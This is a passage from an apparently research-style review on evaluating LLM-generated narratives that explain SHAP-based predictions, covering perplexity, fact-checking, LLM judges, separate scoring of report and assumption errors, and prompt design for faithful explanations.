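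Computing perplexity requires access to token probabilities, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as scoring models. They scored each assumption outside the narrative it came from, because the narrative may have induced the claim. If a misleading table shows exercise harming health, a generator has to explain it, and by the end of the paragraph "Exercise is unhealthy" may seem natural to write. On its own, that sentence has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy" under Llama 3 8B. Scoring one language model's text with another can make sense for the same reason, since the scoring model isn't given the table that the generator had to explain.

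### One success and several failures

To test the idea, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took the 47 genuine assumptions from their random sample of 50 and rewrote them by hand to sound unreasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell for the other five, but those falls were small compared with the average change. The largest fall was for an assumption about students' social lives, and both the original and the rewritten version are easy to defend.

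The researchers then scored narratives generated from tables with reversed signs in the same way. Perplexity should have been higher for these narratives if it could detect unreasonable assumptions. The table below gives the average perplexity on ordinary tables and the change on reversed ones, with ranges over four runs.

| Writer | Ordinary tables (Llama 3 8B) | Change on reversed tables (Llama 3 8B) | Change on reversed tables (Mistral 7B) |
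|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95–103 | −7 to +13 | −4 to +15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84–88 | −1 to +14 | 0 to +9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85–93 | −18 to −12 | −14 to −9 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 74–85 | −16 to −4 | −16 to −4 |
| Humans | 85–92 | – | – |

For Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, perplexity was lower in every run when the tables were nonsensical than when they were real. The reasons these two generators gave for nonsensical tables were therefore more predictable under both scoring models. Results for the other two generators were mixed.

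The generators had changed some of the reversed signs back, and the reasons they gave for those signs were presumably ordinary. That could have made a rise in perplexity smaller, but it can't easily explain a fall. Mistral Large changed the fewest signs back, and its perplexity still fell.

He and Martens tried perplexity as a metric in a pilot experiment and dropped it. It differed only negligibly between narratives before and after their system had repaired them, and they could not interpret the differences. This is weak evidence against perplexity. Most of the narratives had passed the check from the start, and the repairs mainly concerned ranks, signs and values, so many of the assumptions had no reason to change.

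They also describe the metric as failing when assumptions sit inside full paragraphs, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scored extracted sentences in both tests. The failure more likely depends on who wrote the unreasonable assumptions. People wrote the ones in the first test to sound wrong, while generators produced the ones in the second, which were meant to sound right.

Cedro and Martens looked at whole explanations instead of single assumptions. They wrote a deliberately empty text with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". Its perplexity was 17.4, only slightly worse than the 15.1 of a real narrative about a loan. The empty text did better on some other automatic measures. For example, verbs made up 19% of its words, compared with 10% in the narrative. Rigid templates that repeat one phrase for every feature had the lowest perplexities,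 averaging about 4 to 5 on most of the six datasets, while explanations written by a language model averaged between 7 and 23.

### Why perplexity fails

Wording and length can affect perplexity more than plausibility does. Two example texts by Cedro and Martens show this. The sentence "The model predicts Good Credit Risk" has a perplexity of 491, and adding "for this applicant" lowers it to 118, although the meaning hardly changes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn that spelling and uncommon phrasing also affect the score. Their hand-rewritten assumptions probably stayed close to the original wording, which would have kept such effects small, but the reasons a generator writes for two different tables can have little wording in common.

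Perplexity does not closely match the probability judgments a language model gives when asked directly. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had models judge how probable various "if…then" statements were and computed the perplexity of the same statements. The two measures correlated only weakly to moderately.

Another problem is that a generator can find a plausible reason for almost any sign. If the table shows going out raising a student's chance of passing, the generator can say that sociable students find people to study with. Both this reason and "late nights cut into study" may well be true, so one is not the negation of the other. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results on reversed tables.

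In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) show how easily a language model can argue both ways. They had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of 200 answers to common-sense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for the answer "bedroom" on the grounds that a bedroom is private, and against it on the grounds that many people have to share theirs. People rated the answers on a five-point scale. Arguments in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point, and arguments against lowered the average rating of correct answers by more than a point.

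The scoring model may also share the generator's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. If the generator and the scoring model have learned the same popular misconception, an assumption based on it will have low perplexity.

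When the tables were reversed, Mistral 7B's scores for the assumptions in Llama 3 70B's text fell by roughly 17%, proportionally similar to the drop in Llama 3 8B's scores. If shared beliefs explain the drop, they must extend beyond the Llama family.

Finally, averaging can hide a single bad claim. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme case for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a language model of a common type can copy some sufficiently long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly even though its perplexity is close to the minimum of 1. The paper's experiments used a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end, since one wrong digit barely affects an average over hundreds of digits.

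An assumption's meaning may depend on a single "not" or "un-", which can be hard to detect from its perplexity. Averaging over a narrative can also hide an unusual assumption. Four assumptions with perplexities of 60, 60, 60 and 220 have the same mean as four that all score 100, but only the first set contains a claim that stands out.

### What other methods can establish

Each of the alternatives to perplexity tests something different:

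| Method | What a favourable result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the negation | A scoring model finds the claim more expected than its denial | Whether the claim is true |
| Plausibility ranking | A scoring model finds the claim more expected than other candidates | Whether any candidate is true |
| Fact-checking | A published source supports the claim | Whether the source is right and covers people like these |
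| Test in the training data | The relation exists among the cases the prediction model learned from | Whether one thing causes the other |
| Language-model judge | Another model accepts the claim | Whether the two models share an error |
| Domain expert | An informed person accepts the claim | Whether other experts would agree |

Comparing a claim with its negation removes much of the effect of wording, because the two sentences are nearly identical. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) also used paired comparison, testing whether language models could distinguish real research abstracts from copies with altered results. Choosing the version with the lower perplexity was more accurate than the judgments of human neuroscientists.

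Scoring only the word that makes a sentence plausible or implausible also helps. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that comparing the probabilities models assigned to this word distinguished plausible sentences from implausible ones about 90% of the time. Comparing whole sentences was less accurate, because the models tended to adjust after an unexpected word and assign higher probabilities to the rest of the sentence. In the exercise example, an evaluator would therefore compare the probabilities of "healthy" and "unhealthy" after "Exercise is".

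Many assumptions have no such handy opposite, and inserting "not" is risky. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. The models preferred the right answer to 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but often not far enough to change the preferred answer.

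Newer models have related problems. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Models that had answered the ordinary question correctly often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The researchers measured confidence in the open models and found that this happened more often when the model was more confident in its original answer. Comparing a claim with its negation may therefore be least reliable for the most familiar claims, the kind that generators tend to add.

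Plausibility ranking extends the comparison to more than two candidates. *PRobELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024) had models rank 11 statements by perplexity. One statement, for example that the Brazilian footballer Marcelo had gained Spanish citizenship, had become a recorded fact only after the model's training data ended. The other ten were less plausible alternatives. The models ranked the right statement first in 9–53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 9% by chance. Models that did well on tests of factual knowledge did not always do well here. All ten models tested were small and are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

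For narratives, a ranking could show that "late nights cut into study" is a more expected reason than nine alternatives, but the result would depend on who chose the alternatives.

**Fact-checking against sources.** A fact-checker looks for evidence outside any model's memory. It is the only automatic method in the table that can show a general claim to be true or false by pointing to a document, but often no document settles the matter. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had professional annotators check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. For each claim, the annotators could consult up to ten pages from websites the researchers had vetted. They found support for 49% of the claims and contrary evidence for 13%. The pages were not enough to decide another 29%, and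 the remaining 9% were claims that evidence could not settle, such as opinions.

A larger share of the assumptions in narratives would probably remain undecided, because they seldom contain a name or date to search for. For example, "Aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football" is close to an opinion.

Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking three assumptions in each of the 2,000 narratives in the audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues would cost $45,000. The real cost could be much lower, because generators probably repeat the same few reasons, and an evaluator needs to check each distinct reason only once.

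Language models can do the checking more cheaply but less reliably. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. They also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. The four open models did worse when they also saw the surrounding question and answer, which is another reason to check an assumption outside its narrative.

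*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, with human annotators. They agreed on 69% of claims, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even this may overstate VeriScore's accuracy, because the annotators mainly relied on the same search results.

Part of the disagreement comes from the human annotators. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged whether the same evidence supported a claim, and they agreed in 78–84% of cases, or about 0.5 after correction for chance. Agreement was higher when Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the exact passage behind an earlier verdict. Both annotators' labels matched that verdict for 94% of 50 claims. A fact-check is therefore easier to trust if it includes the passage it was based on.

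**Judges and experts.** The quickest option is to ask a strong language model whether an assumption is reasonable. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written news, found moderate agreement between an AI judge and expert evaluators on whether claims were true. The judge was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one. However, fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts true, and decided that the judge was right or had a reasonable point in 60% of them. Treating experts' labels as the truth can therefore make a judge seem less accurate than it is.

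Adding a second judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with another kind of automatic judge and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors, so combining them brought only small gains. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. He and Martens decided against a language-model judge because its verdicts can be inconsistent and depend heavily on the prompt.

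A judge should also see the assumption without the narrative around it, because the narrative is in effect an argument for the assumption, and arguments can shift ratings. When Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 language models as raters, arguments for an answer raised its rating and arguments against it lowered the rating, much as with people.

Domain experts may know things that a search would not find. A teacher, for example, may know that students at one school mostly go out on Saturdays. But experts often disagree. Their chance-corrected agreement on the two sets of claims in *NewsBench* was 0.47 and 0.39. In the VeriScore study, annotators gave the same answer 73% of the time on claims about the arts and humanities, but their agreement was only 0.06 after correcting for chance, as can happen when most claims get the same label. An evaluator who relies on experts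 should have at least two judge each assumption and should report how often they disagree.

### Two checks on "late nights cut into study"

Fact-checking and a test in the training data would examine this reason from the student narrative in different ways.

A fact-checker first has to make the claim precise, because "cut into study" could mean fewer hours of study or less effective study. One version is that secondary-school students who often stay out late on school nights spend less time studying than similar students who don't. A search might turn up a study showing that university students who sleep less get lower grades. That study covers different students and measures sleep and grades instead of late nights and study hours, so the right label would be "not enough information". A survey that recorded evenings out and study hours at several schools could support or contradict the claim,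 though showing that the late nights were the cause would take a trial.

For the second check, the developer looks at the students in the prediction model's training data. No column records late nights, so the developer has to use going out as a substitute, which is imperfect because some students go out in the afternoon. The developer can then compare study time between students who go out a lot and those who rarely do, within groups of similar age and past results.

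The dataset that Cedro and Martens used has 395 students, so a correlation weaker than about 0.10 would be hard to tell from chance. Within smaller groups, the threshold would be higher. A clear negative correlation between going out and studying would fit the assumption but not prove it, since students who dislike school may both go out more and study less. If there were no correlation, the assumption would have little support among these students, though it could still be true elsewhere.

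Nobody appears to have measured how accurate such data tests are for assumptions in narratives. Their advantage is that they use the population the model learned from. If the training data disagree with research on students in general, the training data are the better guide to what the model could have learned. The research is more useful to a student deciding whether to stay in more often.

### A true reason may not be the model's reason

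Suppose late nights do cut into study, and another hypothetical student has a SHAP value of −0.05 for going out. If a narrative says that going out lowered the chance "because late nights cut into study", the report is accurate and the assumption is true, but the prediction model may still rely on going out for a different reason. For example, the students who go out most may also be the ones who skip homework.

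Study time is one of the model's own features, which already gives some reason for doubt. If a developer changes going out in this student's row but keeps the recorded study time fixed, any change in the prediction must come from information that going out adds beyond recorded study time. Late nights might still matter in this way, for instance if students overstate how much they study or are too tired to learn much, but the simplest version of the reason no longer works.

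The experiment outlined earlier for past failures can be adapted to going out:

1. In this student's row, lower going out from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, and record each prediction. If the chance of passing never rises, the reason has no effect to explain in this range.
2. Do the same for many other students, using only combinations of values that resemble real students.
3. Compare the size of the effect for students with low and high recorded study time. If the model treats going out as a sign of lost study, going out should matter less for students who evidently study a lot anyway.

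Suppose that lowering "going out" from 5 to 2 raises the chance by 0.06 among students who study little and by 0.01 among those who study a lot. This would be consistent with the narrative's reason. A rise of 0.04 in both groups would count against that reason.

A developer who can retrain the model can run another test by leaving out the study time column. If going out carries information about study, its influence should grow without this more direct measure. If its influence stays the same, it probably stands for something else. Random forests vary a little from one training run to the next, so the developer should train several with the column and several without it. This test shows what a model can learn from the data, but only the first experiment examines the model that made the prediction. Either test can provide evidence against the reason, but neither can prove it, because the model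 has never received any data on late nights.

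## Why the two kinds of error need separate scores

An evaluator who has scored both the reports and the assumptions in a narrative could merge the results into one number. The case against doing so rests on three premises:

1. Reports and assumptions answer to different evidence.
2. Either can be right while the other is wrong.
3. Errors in reports need different remedies from errors in assumptions.

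If these hold, a combined score hides what its user needs to know, namely what went wrong and how to fix it.

### Different evidence

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, divides language models' hallucinations in a similar way. Factuality hallucinations conflict with knowledge of the world, while faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the material the model received. In the student example, the input table shows whether going out raised the predicted chance, but only research on students could show whether late nights cut into study.

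Two scores don't cover everything a narrative may contain, though, because claims about what the prediction model has learned need experiments on that model.

### Four sentences about going out

In the student table, going out raised the predicted chance of passing by 0.02. A generator could get the report right or wrong, and could attach a sound or a doubtful reason to it:

| Sentence | Report | Reason |
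|---|---|---|
| Going out raised the chance because sociable students find people to study with. | Correct | Sound |
| Going out lowered the chance because late nights cut into study. | Wrong | Sound |
| Going out raised the chance because parties improve concentration. | Correct | Doubtful |
| Going out lowered the chance because seeing friends weakens the memory. | Wrong | Doubtful |

"Sound" and "doubtful" describe how an informed reader would probably judge the reasons, which nobody has checked. All four sentences are possible, so an evaluator can't infer whether the reason is correct from whether the report is correct.

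Readers are most likely to accept the sentence about late nights. Without the table, they can only compare it with what they already believe. Most people would guess that going out a lot harms a student's results, and both the direction and the reason in the sentence fit that guess. The sentence about parties gives an unexpected direction and a weak reason, so the same readers will probably doubt all of it, including the correct report. In the sentence about memory, they may reject the reason and still believe the false direction.

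Something similar can happen when language models explain their own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs, and warn that a convincing explanation can hide that it is unfaithful.

In He and Martens' student data, the SHAP table showed that a lack of educational support from the family had raised one student's predicted chance of passing. But the narrative presented it as a drawback, as most readers would expect.

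Such cases also show that the two kinds of error can be linked, even though each can occur alone. A generator may reverse a sign because it can produce a good reason for the opposite direction. If so, a narrative's reasons could look better as its reports get worse, and the two changes would partly cancel out in an average score.

### Different remedies

A program that has the input table can correct "lowered" to "raised" without knowing anything about students. The table isn't enough to repair a doubtful reason, so someone has to find evidence for the reason, weaken its wording or delete it.

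Fixing one problem can also make the other worse. The simplest version of He and Martens' repair system gave the generator only a list of the features with errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of revision reduced narratives with apparent errors from 30 to 3 out of 100. Two other versions gave more detailed feedback on these errors and added an agent that suggested ways to make the text more coherent. They left 28 and 25 narratives with apparent errors, and rank agreement fell from 0.905 to 0.860 and 0.878.

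The added agent worked from the narrative without the table. It might suggest grouping similar features, which could disturb their ranking, or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. This is only indirect evidence about assumptions, because coherence also covers things like smooth transitions, and the researchers did not fact-check the reasons. But it shows that anyone who makes a narrative sound more sensible needs to check separately that it still agrees with the table.

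It is also best to correct the reports first and then extract and check the assumptions again. Correcting only the direction in the sentence about late nights would produce "Going out raised the chance because late nights cut into study", which makes no sense. The reason has to be removed as well, although it may be true.

### What a combined score hides

Suppose two narratives each describe the directions of four features and give one reason for each. The first gets all four directions right, but research contradicts two of its reasons. The second reverses two directions, but research supports all its reasons. Each makes six correct claims out of eight, so both get a combined score of 0.75. But a reader of the second narrative would believe the opposite of what the table shows about two of the features.

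A generator could also raise a combined score by adding safe remarks. A narrative that states only four directions, one of them reversed, scores 0.75. Adding six true statements such as "Learning takes time" would raise its score to 0.9 without making its report of the directions any more accurate.

### Three objections

**One factual-accuracy score would be enough.** Readers want true sentences and hardly care whether the evidence comes from a table or a library. An evaluator could check each claim against the relevant evidence and report one accuracy score.

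*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines a label that works much like this. A text counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c for which

(the reference contradicts c) or (c is a specific factual claim and c is untrue).

The paper contrasts this with a faithfulness label, which applies if the reference doesn't support at least one of the claims. With the student table as the reference, the faithfulness label would apply to all four sentences about going out, because the table supports none of the reasons. The factual label would apply to both sentences that say "lowered". It might not apply to the sentence about parties, because that claim is general and the paper's examples of specific factual claims are dates, names, numbers and statements about entities.

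The factual label helps decide whether a text contains any error, but it can't separate the sentence about late nights from the one about memory, which needs more repair. A percentage of true claims would have the same weakness, and the evaluator would also have to decide how to treat unsettled claims. Leaving them out would let a narrative with 20 unchecked reasons score as well as one with none, while counting them as false would penalise reasons that may well be true.

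The objection that any added claim should count as unfaithful is strongest where people may contest a decision. Suppose a school uses the prediction to assign the student to compulsory remedial classes. The student can dispute the recorded number of absences, or object to the use of absences at all. But an explanation that mentions late nights might lead the student to collect proof of being home by ten, although the prediction model has no data on when students come home.

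Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. General claims about students are not obviously part of either. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that, when the stakes are high, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation would. A plain report also only needs to be checked against the table.

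The main reply is that plain reports can be hard to understand. Readers who have to work out how the features connect may also supply their own reasons, which no evaluator can check.

Martens and colleagues found that narratives helped comprehension. They had 68 people answer questions about credit predictions, using a narrative for some and a SHAP chart for others. With a narrative, 83.8% chose the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant had received an assessment, compared with 33.8% with a chart. When asked how the model would respond if two features changed, 64.7% answered correctly with a narrative and 48.5% with a chart. A third question showed no significant difference.

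This experiment compared narratives with charts, so it doesn't show that the added reasons helped. A plain report in ordinary sentences might have done just as well. Cedro and Martens give an example of a connected narrative without outside reasons, in which a loan applicant's age acts as the "strongest counterweight" to the amount requested. (It also says that the model "starts by looking at" the amount, a sequence that no SHAP table contains, so leaving out assumptions doesn't prevent unsupported claims about the model.)

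For contested decisions, a plain report is therefore probably the safer choice. A school could allow no assumptions, but it would have to count them separately to enforce that rule. Treating every assumption as unfaithful would be less helpful, because a correct report with an added reason would then fail in the same way as a report that reversed a sign. In other settings, added assumptions may be worth having. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that content from outside the prompt can still be useful if it is factual, and a teacher looking for ways to help a student might welcome a well-supported suggestion.

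Users want a single score. A bank choosing among five generators must pick one, and a supplier with two scores can advertise whichever is better. Someone eventually has to weigh the scores against each other, so the evaluator might as well do it.

The right weights for combining the two scores depend on the use. Suppose generator A has a sign agreement of 0.98 and evidence supports 60% of its assumptions, while generator B has a sign agreement of 0.85 and evidence supports 95% of its assumptions. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.79. If sign agreement counts for 80% of the total, A scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.87. The order changes when the weight on sign agreement passes about 73%. A lender writing refusal letters and a teacher preparing a discussion could reasonably choose weights on opposite sides of that point, but only if they receive the two scores separately.

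A user who needs a simple rule for reaching one decision can apply the scores in sequence, for example by rejecting every narrative with a reversed sign and then choosing the generator whose assumptions have the best support. The user then doesn't have to decide how many doubtful reasons are as bad as one false report.

### Why ratings can't replace either score

Asking people whether a narrative is convincing is quick and can produce high ratings. In another survey from 2023 by Martens and colleagues, 66 people from a general audience found GPT-4's narratives, called SHAPstories, convincing in 93.2% of cases. They saw the narrative and an overview of the features but no SHAP values, so they couldn't tell whether the narrative's ranks and directions were correct.

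Thirty-six data scientists did see the SHAP values and found the narratives convincing in 77.8% of cases. Five objected that the narratives made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. The two groups differed in both expertise and what they saw, so either difference, or both, could explain the gap between them. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that expertise alone can change such ratings, since a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a layperson finds convincing.

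One narrative printed in the 2023 paper describes a loan applicant as living in their own house, but the applicant's housing is listed as "rent" in the data. Readers can easily find this mistake by checking the narrative against the data, but it is practically impossible to find otherwise.

Ratings also don't show whether a narrative helps anyone make a better decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used SHAP values to write explanations of 60 forecasts. In an earlier study, explanations written with the same method had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two models then acted as judges, standing in for readers without technical training, and no people took part. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments,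 and the table shows how often the judges were right.

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Repeat this task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
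| Recognise that a forecast from abnormal inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant, though the results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with a placebo, which explained a different week's forecast. The increase for the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance and did not differ significantly from the increase for real explanations. An explanation of the wrong forecast can therefore leave a judge almost as confident as the right explanation would. In the first experiment, adding an explanation to the SHAP values and performance figures did not raise confidence significantly.

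In the last and most worrying experiment, the researchers replaced the household's past consumption with values that were abnormal for the season, recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values, and generated new explanations. These explanations halved the judges' success at recognising unreliable forecasts. For normal inputs, explanations raised the share of forecasts the judges correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. The judges therefore seem to have become more inclined to answer "reliable" in general.

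The generators' prompt may be partly responsible, because it included an instruction to explain how much confidence the forecast deserved. One printed example contains the advice "you can reasonably trust the prediction", although the forecast was 15.7% off. An explanation without such advice might have done less harm. People might also react differently from the two models, and Lukassen and colleagues call for studies with human readers.

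According to the researchers, the explanations in the last experiment described the SHAP values for the abnormal inputs faithfully. Neither checking agreement with the table nor fact-checking the general claims would therefore have revealed the problem. Finding out whether narratives improve decisions requires a direct test, in addition to scoring the reports and the assumptions.

### A reporting template

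The template below keeps the results apart and is filled in for the constructed student narrative. The agreement scores use the formulas given earlier.

| Item | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 1/4 | Going out comes second instead of fourth, which displaces two other features |
| Sign agreement | 3/4 | Going out has the wrong direction |
| Value agreement | 2/3 | 10 absences instead of 12; no value for study time |
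| Coverage | 4/4 | All required features appear |
| Unsupported model claims | 0 | Reading each "because" as background |
| Assumptions | 3 | Gaps in earlier material, late nights, missed lessons |
| Supported | 0/3 | – |
| Contradicted | 0/3 | – |
| Unchecked or undecided | 3/3 | Nobody has looked for evidence |
| Assumptions explaining a reversed sign | 1 | Late nights |

The last row is there because separate totals don't show which errors occur together. It counts sentences like the one about late nights, where a reasonable assumption makes a false report easier to believe. Perplexity has no row because it didn't reliably distinguish reasonable assumptions from unreasonable ones.

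The results should include counts as well as percentages, since "100% unchecked" could refer to three assumptions or three hundred. An evaluator should also distinguish claims nobody has checked from those that remained undecided after a search. Suppose a fact-checker finds good evidence for the claims about earlier material and missed lessons, but too little to decide the claim about late nights. The share of supported assumptions would rise to 2/3 and the share of unchecked or undecided ones would fall to 1/3, but the agreement scores would stay the same.

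If an editor then corrected the direction for going out and deleted the reason about late nights, sign agreement would rise to 4/4. Two assumptions would remain, both supported, and the last row would be zero. Rank agreement would stay at 1/4 until the editor also moved going out to the end of the list.

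## Writing and repairing explanations so that the two stay apart

An editor can correct a single narrative by hand, but a bank or school that produces thousands needs a prompt that prevents most errors and an automatic way to repair the rest. Before writing the prompt, the developer has to decide how the generator should treat assumptions:

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
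| Forbid assumptions | Reasons that make a false report easier to believe | Readers get no help in making sense of the factors and may supply their own reasons |
| Allow them only in a separate, marked field | Confusion between reports and background | The text gets longer, and each reason stands apart from the factor it concerns |
| Allow only assumptions from approved sources | Reasons that nobody has checked | Someone has to collect the sources, and some factors will have none |

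These rules only work if the generator follows them, and none of them corrects errors in the reports.

### Forbidding assumptions

An explanation can be easy to read without adding assumptions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. One of its features is named "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". Instead of using that name, the generator can write about "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline", which is much easier to read and adds no general claim about the world.

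The loss in readability comes mainly from leaving out causal links. One of Cedro and Martens' proposed rules for narratives requires the text to identify the "underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction. A SHAP table contains none, so this rule encourages the generator to add them. One narrative written under these rules ends by suggesting that a loan decision reflects "broader trends where responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". But causal wording doesn't always need outside knowledge. Another of their examples uses "as a result" only to connect the listed factors with the prediction.

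Plain text can also mislead. In one loan example, the amount requested pushed the prediction towards bad credit risk. The text produced by a fixed template was that the model predicted good credit risk and that the amount had "a positive influence on the prediction". Most readers would think this meant the amount had helped the applicant. A prompt or template should therefore name the outcome that each factor made more or less likely.

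### Prompt limits and expert review at a bank

The OCBC system gives the generator the ten features with the largest SHAP values for a customer. The prompt forbids it from citing other features or speculating beyond the data. The output has a fixed structure of red flags, reasons and references to the features that support them. Experts periodically rate the narratives.

The published outputs don't always follow such instructions. One narrative mentions a customer's five open accounts and recent rise in activity, then adds that this "could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". SHAP values cannot confirm a customer's intentions. The prompt may have encouraged this addition, because it also includes a request for "potential suspicious patterns". A program could check that every reference names one of the ten features, but the claim about illicit purposes would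 pass if it cited the number of accounts.

Blinded evaluators scored narratives about 20 alerts for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. GPT-OSS-120B, which the bank chose, averaged 4.20, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B (3.65) and Gemma-3-27B (2.55). Common errors included exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues responded with stricter prompt limits and periodic review, but they warn that the models can still produce plausible misstatements.

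Analysts confirmed that 89% of the new system's alerts concerned money mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. This is a good result for the prediction model, but it is little evidence about the quality of the narratives. For example, an analyst confirmed the alert about the five accounts, but that doesn't show the speculation was sound. All 20 alerts in the accuracy test also concerned confirmed mules, so the test didn't cover what the generator writes about innocent customers, whom such speculation could harm most.

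### Detailed instructions and ready-made comparisons

Instructions do help with reported claims. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt, which contained the data and a brief request for a narrative, with the detailed prompt from their main experiments, whose rules include making ranks and signs clear. With the detailed prompt, all four generators had higher rank agreement, by 0.13 to 0.19 (from 0.80 to 0.93 for GPT-4o), and higher sign agreement, by 0.06 to 0.19. Value agreement was already high and changed little.

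The two prompts differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which instruction helped most. Some of the gain may also come from clearer wording, which makes ranks easier to extract correctly.

Another option is to leave the generator fewer conclusions to draw. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had language models describe how the importance of features in a stock-prediction model had changed over six months. The language models had to cite an evidence identifier for each factual claim and could abstain if they had no evidence. When a program worked out the trends and ranking changes beforehand, the share of claims that matched permitted evidence rose from 0.696 to 0.996 for Qwen3-32B.

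The citation rule was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the ready-made comparisons. The score covers a structured list of claims that the generator produced alongside its prose, and the prose could still differ from the list. For the student table, a program could add columns with entries such as "second most important" and "raised the chance", so that the generator would only have to copy them.

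### Supplying approved sources

The generator can also receive a list of expert-approved background claims, each with its source. A school might include a study of absences among students of the same age. The generator would cite the entry it used, and a program would reject any citation not on the list.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues based their narratives about heart-failure patients on retrieved documents. On criteria meant to reflect human judgment, the narratives scored 0.807 overall, compared with 0.558 for plain SHAP output. The gap was largest for how well the explanation helped readers make sense of the prediction (0.793 against 0.270). This comparison doesn't show how much the documents contributed, because it didn't include narratives written without them.

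Kim, Cho and colleagues tested a different kind of added context. They gave the generator past periods with similar changes in feature importance, with the model's accuracy in each period and the market's returns the following month. They treated this material as context for comparison, not as a forecast or evidence of a cause. People rated the resulting narratives as more useful, but the structured claims were no more faithful.

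The developer should confirm that each source supports its claim before any narrative uses it, because readers may not check the links themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people using an AI search tool rarely clicked on source links. It also cites an evaluation that found popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in their answers.

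### How readers respond to marked text

Research on marking uncertainty suggests that readers may also react to marked assumptions in unexpected ways. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. The other groups saw the uncertainty as a single score for the whole answer, as scores for individual steps in a diagram of the reasoning, or as red highlighting on individual words.

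Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for individual steps did not, but they led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links to check the answer. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

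*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of a text, warns that readers who see some passages highlighted may conclude that someone has checked the rest. In a narrative with marked assumptions, they could take every unmarked sentence as verified, including one with a reversed sign.

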